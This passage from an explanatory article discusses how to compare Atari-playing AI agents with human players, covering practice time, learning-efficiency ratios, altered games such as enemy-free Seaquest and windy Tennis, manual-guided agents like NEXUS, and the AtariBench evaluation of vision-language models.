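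If the limit did hold for the others, it put them at a disadvantage. An agent that collects 2,380 points in 30 minutes of Enduro cannot reach a record of 9,500 in that time, however well it drives. Fan defends the limit because it rewards agents that score quickly and prevents them from running in a circle forever in games such as Kangaroo. The limit is reasonable for comparing agents with each other, but poorly suited to comparing them with records that people set without it.

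Fan concluded in 2021 that at least 35 human records were still unbroken and that it was too early to speak of superhuman performance. That figure fits the best single agent, GDI-H3, which had beaten 22 of 57 records. But Agent57 had beaten the records in Alien, Fishing Derby and Frostbite, where GDI-H3 fell short, so fewer than 35 records remained unbroken by any agent.

### Practice time

Comparisons with human records use only the final scores, not how long the player took to reach them. Fan argues that an agent should count as superhuman only if it also learns efficiently, and proposes that 200 million frames, or 38 days of play, should be enough. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, or almost 53 years of play. Fan points out that no person can have practised an Atari game for that long, since the games were not yet that old.

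The tester had about two hours of practice, which is 432,000 frames at 60 frames a second. DQN and GDI-H3 had about 460 times as much. Agent57 had about 230,000 times as much over its full run, although it needed far less for most games.

Of the common benchmarks, Atari 100k comes closest to the tester's practice time, giving agents just under two hours of play per game. It measures how well an agent plays after about as much experience as the tester had, whereas a 200-million-frame test measures performance after much more.

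SimPLe, an early agent built for short training, learns to predict the game's next screens and practises on those predictions. Fan's tables give its training as a million frames, or less than five hours of play. SimPLe reached 95 per cent of the tester's level in Pong and 207 per cent in Crazy Climber, but its median across games was under 6 per cent. MuZero, trained on 20 billion frames, had a median of 2,041 per cent in the same tables.

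Agents of this kind also make it harder to say what counts as practice. SimPLe's imagined games don't add to the frame count, and neither does training several times on the same stored experience, as MEME does. A frame count measures how much of the real game an agent has seen, not how much computation it used to learn from those frames. An agent can therefore lower its frame count by doing more computation on each frame.

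Even with equal practice time, an agent that begins with pixels has to learn things the human tester already knew, such as what a racket is for. Comparing players by hours of practice therefore partly measures their prior knowledge.

Fan suggests combining practice and performance in a single number:

learning efficiency = score measure / training frames

One way to measure efficiency is to divide a score, such as the mean human-normalised score, by the amount of training. This ratio favours agents that stop early, because learning usually slows as a player improves and the first few points take the least training. SimPLe, with a mean of 25 per cent, comes out about 100 times as efficient as MuZero, with a mean of almost 5,000 per cent, because it trained on so much less. A fair comparison would measure all agents after the same number of frames or record how many frames each needs to reach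 the same score.

The ratio does not work for Tennis, because a program that always sends the "do nothing" action gets a human-normalised score of 154 per cent with no training, so its learning efficiency would be infinite. Measuring the time to pass the tester's score has the same flaw, since an agent passes it as soon as it stops serving. A meaningful practice time for Tennis would have to count the frames until the agent wins more points than it loses. GDI-H3 met that standard within 200 million frames, since Fan lists its Tennis score as 24.

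The tester did not reach that standard in two hours either. The time a person needs to beat the Tennis opponent is an obvious figure to compare with the agents' training times, but it can't be determined from a single average score after two hours.

### Changed games

A person who has learned a game can usually cope with a small change to it, especially one that makes it easier. Researchers can test whether an agent can do the same by training it on the ordinary game and then changing the rules or the objects on the screen. This checks whether the agent has learned something general about the game or only responses that work in familiar situations.

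Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in Seaquest and Kangaroo, reported in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, rescues divers and surfaces for oxygen. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs past attackers towards the top of the level. The researchers trained their agents on the standard games for 200 million frames and then removed every threat, which gives a human player fewer things to deal with.

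The conventional agents in the comparison either did worse in the simplified games or had already been doing badly. Emunds and colleagues had expected this because Delfosse and colleagues had found in *Deep reinforcement learning agents are not even close to human intelligence* (2025) that many deep agents perform substantially worse in Seaquest when the enemies disappear.

Emunds and colleagues designed NEXUS, an agent with separate skills, such as fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing. A layer above the skills chooses which one to use. The agent improved in the simplified Seaquest when written rules made or narrowed that choice. In the simplified Kangaroo, the version with fixed rules lost some performance, and the version that combined rules with learned choices kept more of its performance. A version that learned the whole choice from rewards was less robust than either. The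 rules probably made the agent more robust because a rule such as "fight if an enemy is close" never applies in a sea without enemies, so the agent turns to the divers without having to learn anything new.

Such tests can be hard to interpret. Removing the enemies from Seaquest also removes a source of points, so even a perfect player would score less. A lower score therefore doesn't prove worse play, and researchers need another measure, such as the number of divers rescued. The altered game also shows the agent screens unlike any it has trained on. A person can see that the enemies are gone and change plans, while a network with fixed weights can only apply what it learned before. Some would say the test should measure exactly this ability to adapt, while others would object that the agent never had a chance to learn it. Giving both the agent and the person a short practice period in the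 new version would help to distinguish an inability to adapt from a lack of opportunity to learn.

Comparing agents with people also requires new human scores, because the tester's results apply only to the original games. Emunds and colleagues compared agents only with other agents.

HackAtari, a program that alters Atari games, includes a version of Tennis with wind. The wind pushes the ball off its usual straight path, so a player has to watch the ball and adjust. This could expose an agent that wins by repeating one shot that always beats the opponent. It could also cause problems for Huang and Barbu's manual-based controller, which assumes the ball flies straight.

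An agent that never serves would pass the test if a researcher looked only at the change in score, because it scores 0 with or without wind. Making the opponent weaker would be more revealing. A competent player would win more points against an opponent that often misses, and a person at the tester's level might start to win sets, but the agent that never serves would still score 0.

### The aims in the manual

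A game's score is only a rough guide to what its designers wanted the player to do. Emunds and colleagues therefore also measured progress towards the goals in the game manuals, using the number of divers rescued in Seaquest and progress through the levels in Kangaroo.

The conventional agents mostly shot enemies in Seaquest and dealt with attackers in Kangaroo, and made little progress on the games' goals. NEXUS earned about as many points or more in most cases, and it also rescued more divers in Seaquest and got further through Kangaroo.

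The researchers used the manuals in training NEXUS by giving them to a language model, which proposed the skills, wrote a reward function for each and drafted the rules for choosing between them. A person then checked and corrected the code. Under the rules for Seaquest, the submarine surfaces if oxygen is low or all divers are on board, fights if an enemy is close, and otherwise rescues any diver within reach. All the agents received the positions of objects directly, so they did not have to find them on the screen.

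NEXUS unsurprisingly rescued more divers, since it was rewarded for doing so and the conventional agents were rewarded only with the game's points. The experiment shows that an agent can score highly while neglecting a game's purpose, and that a designer can correct this by stating the purpose. It does not show that NEXUS worked out the purpose by itself. But a person who reads the manual gets the same help, so in this respect NEXUS's situation is closer to a human player's than DQN's was.

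Someone also has to decide which aims count. Many people played Atari games for the highest score and would have ignored the divers in Seaquest if shooting scored more points. The choice is easier in Tennis, where the aim is to win the set. The team did not test Tennis, but an agent could simply be measured by the share of sets it wins.

This share depends strongly on how many points a player wins. The table assumes that the player has the same chance of winning each point and that points do not affect each other.

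| Points won | Games won | Sets won |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | 3% |
| 45% | 38% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 62% | 82% |
| 60% | 74% | 97% |

The human tester won roughly 40 per cent of the points and at that rate would have won about one set in 30. An agent that never serves wins no sets, so the tester does slightly better by that measure, even though the agent has a far higher human-normalised score.

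The share of sets won hardly separates a good player from a perfect one, because a player who wins 60 per cent of the points wins 97 per cent of the sets. It is also of little use early in training, when an agent may be improving steadily without winning any sets. The points won and lost would show that progress.

### General-purpose models

The agents discussed so far learn one game at a time from its rewards. Vision-language models come to a game more as a person does, with broad knowledge and written instructions but no training on that game by the researchers. *AtariBench* tested nine of them on 20 Atari games, including Tennis:

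- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6
- DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 5.1, from two Chinese developers

Before each decision, a model received the game's objective, an explanation of every action, the current screen, and a record of its last three turns and the last three in which it had gained or lost points. It then wrote brief reasoning and chose one to ten actions. The game paused until the model answered, so it was not penalized for slow answers. Each model played every game ten times for 30 seconds, and if a game ended early, a new one began at once.

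Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the models, and random play ranked near the bottom. For 16 of the games, the researchers could also test publicly available agents trained only on that game. These agents came first in 14 of the 16.

The models' main weakness was following movement. The researchers asked them questions with a fixed set of answers about screens from ten of the games. Across the models and settings, accuracy ranged from 61 to 100 per cent on what was visible, but only from 47 to 74 per cent on which way something was moving. More reasoning did not reliably help. In one Breakout example, a model misjudged the ball's direction and then based its plan on the mistake. The same error would be damaging in Tennis, which the benchmark classes as a game of predictive timing.

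Some models also stopped acting, but for a different reason than agents in Tennis. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the whole history of a Breakout game instead of the short record, it chose only "do nothing" in 49 per cent of its turns in the second half of the run, compared with 0.7 per cent with the short record. It apparently kept copying its own earlier turns. Its weights did not change during the test, so it had not learned from losing to avoid playing. A written notice that it had lost a life helped the same model launch the next ball.

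The ranking does not directly measure agents against human level, because it includes no human player. The researchers played every game, but only to make sure that a person could understand it from a 30-second clip. The models also had advantages that the human tester lacked, such as unlimited time to think, and the specialised agents had far more practice than the models or the tester.

The results also cannot be placed on the human-normalised scale, because 30 seconds of Tennis is enough for only a few points. A run may last only 15 seconds at normal speed, since the benchmark counts 30 frames per second while the console shows 60. A model that lost both of the points it played would score −2, which would convert to 141 per cent when compared with the tester's −8.3 from much longer play. Scores from such short runs are also close to 0 whatever the model does, which makes it hard to tell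 a weak player from one that never serves.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since the test, so its ranking does not show what the best general-purpose models can do now. To compare today's models with people in Tennis, researchers would need to have both play full sets with the same instructions.
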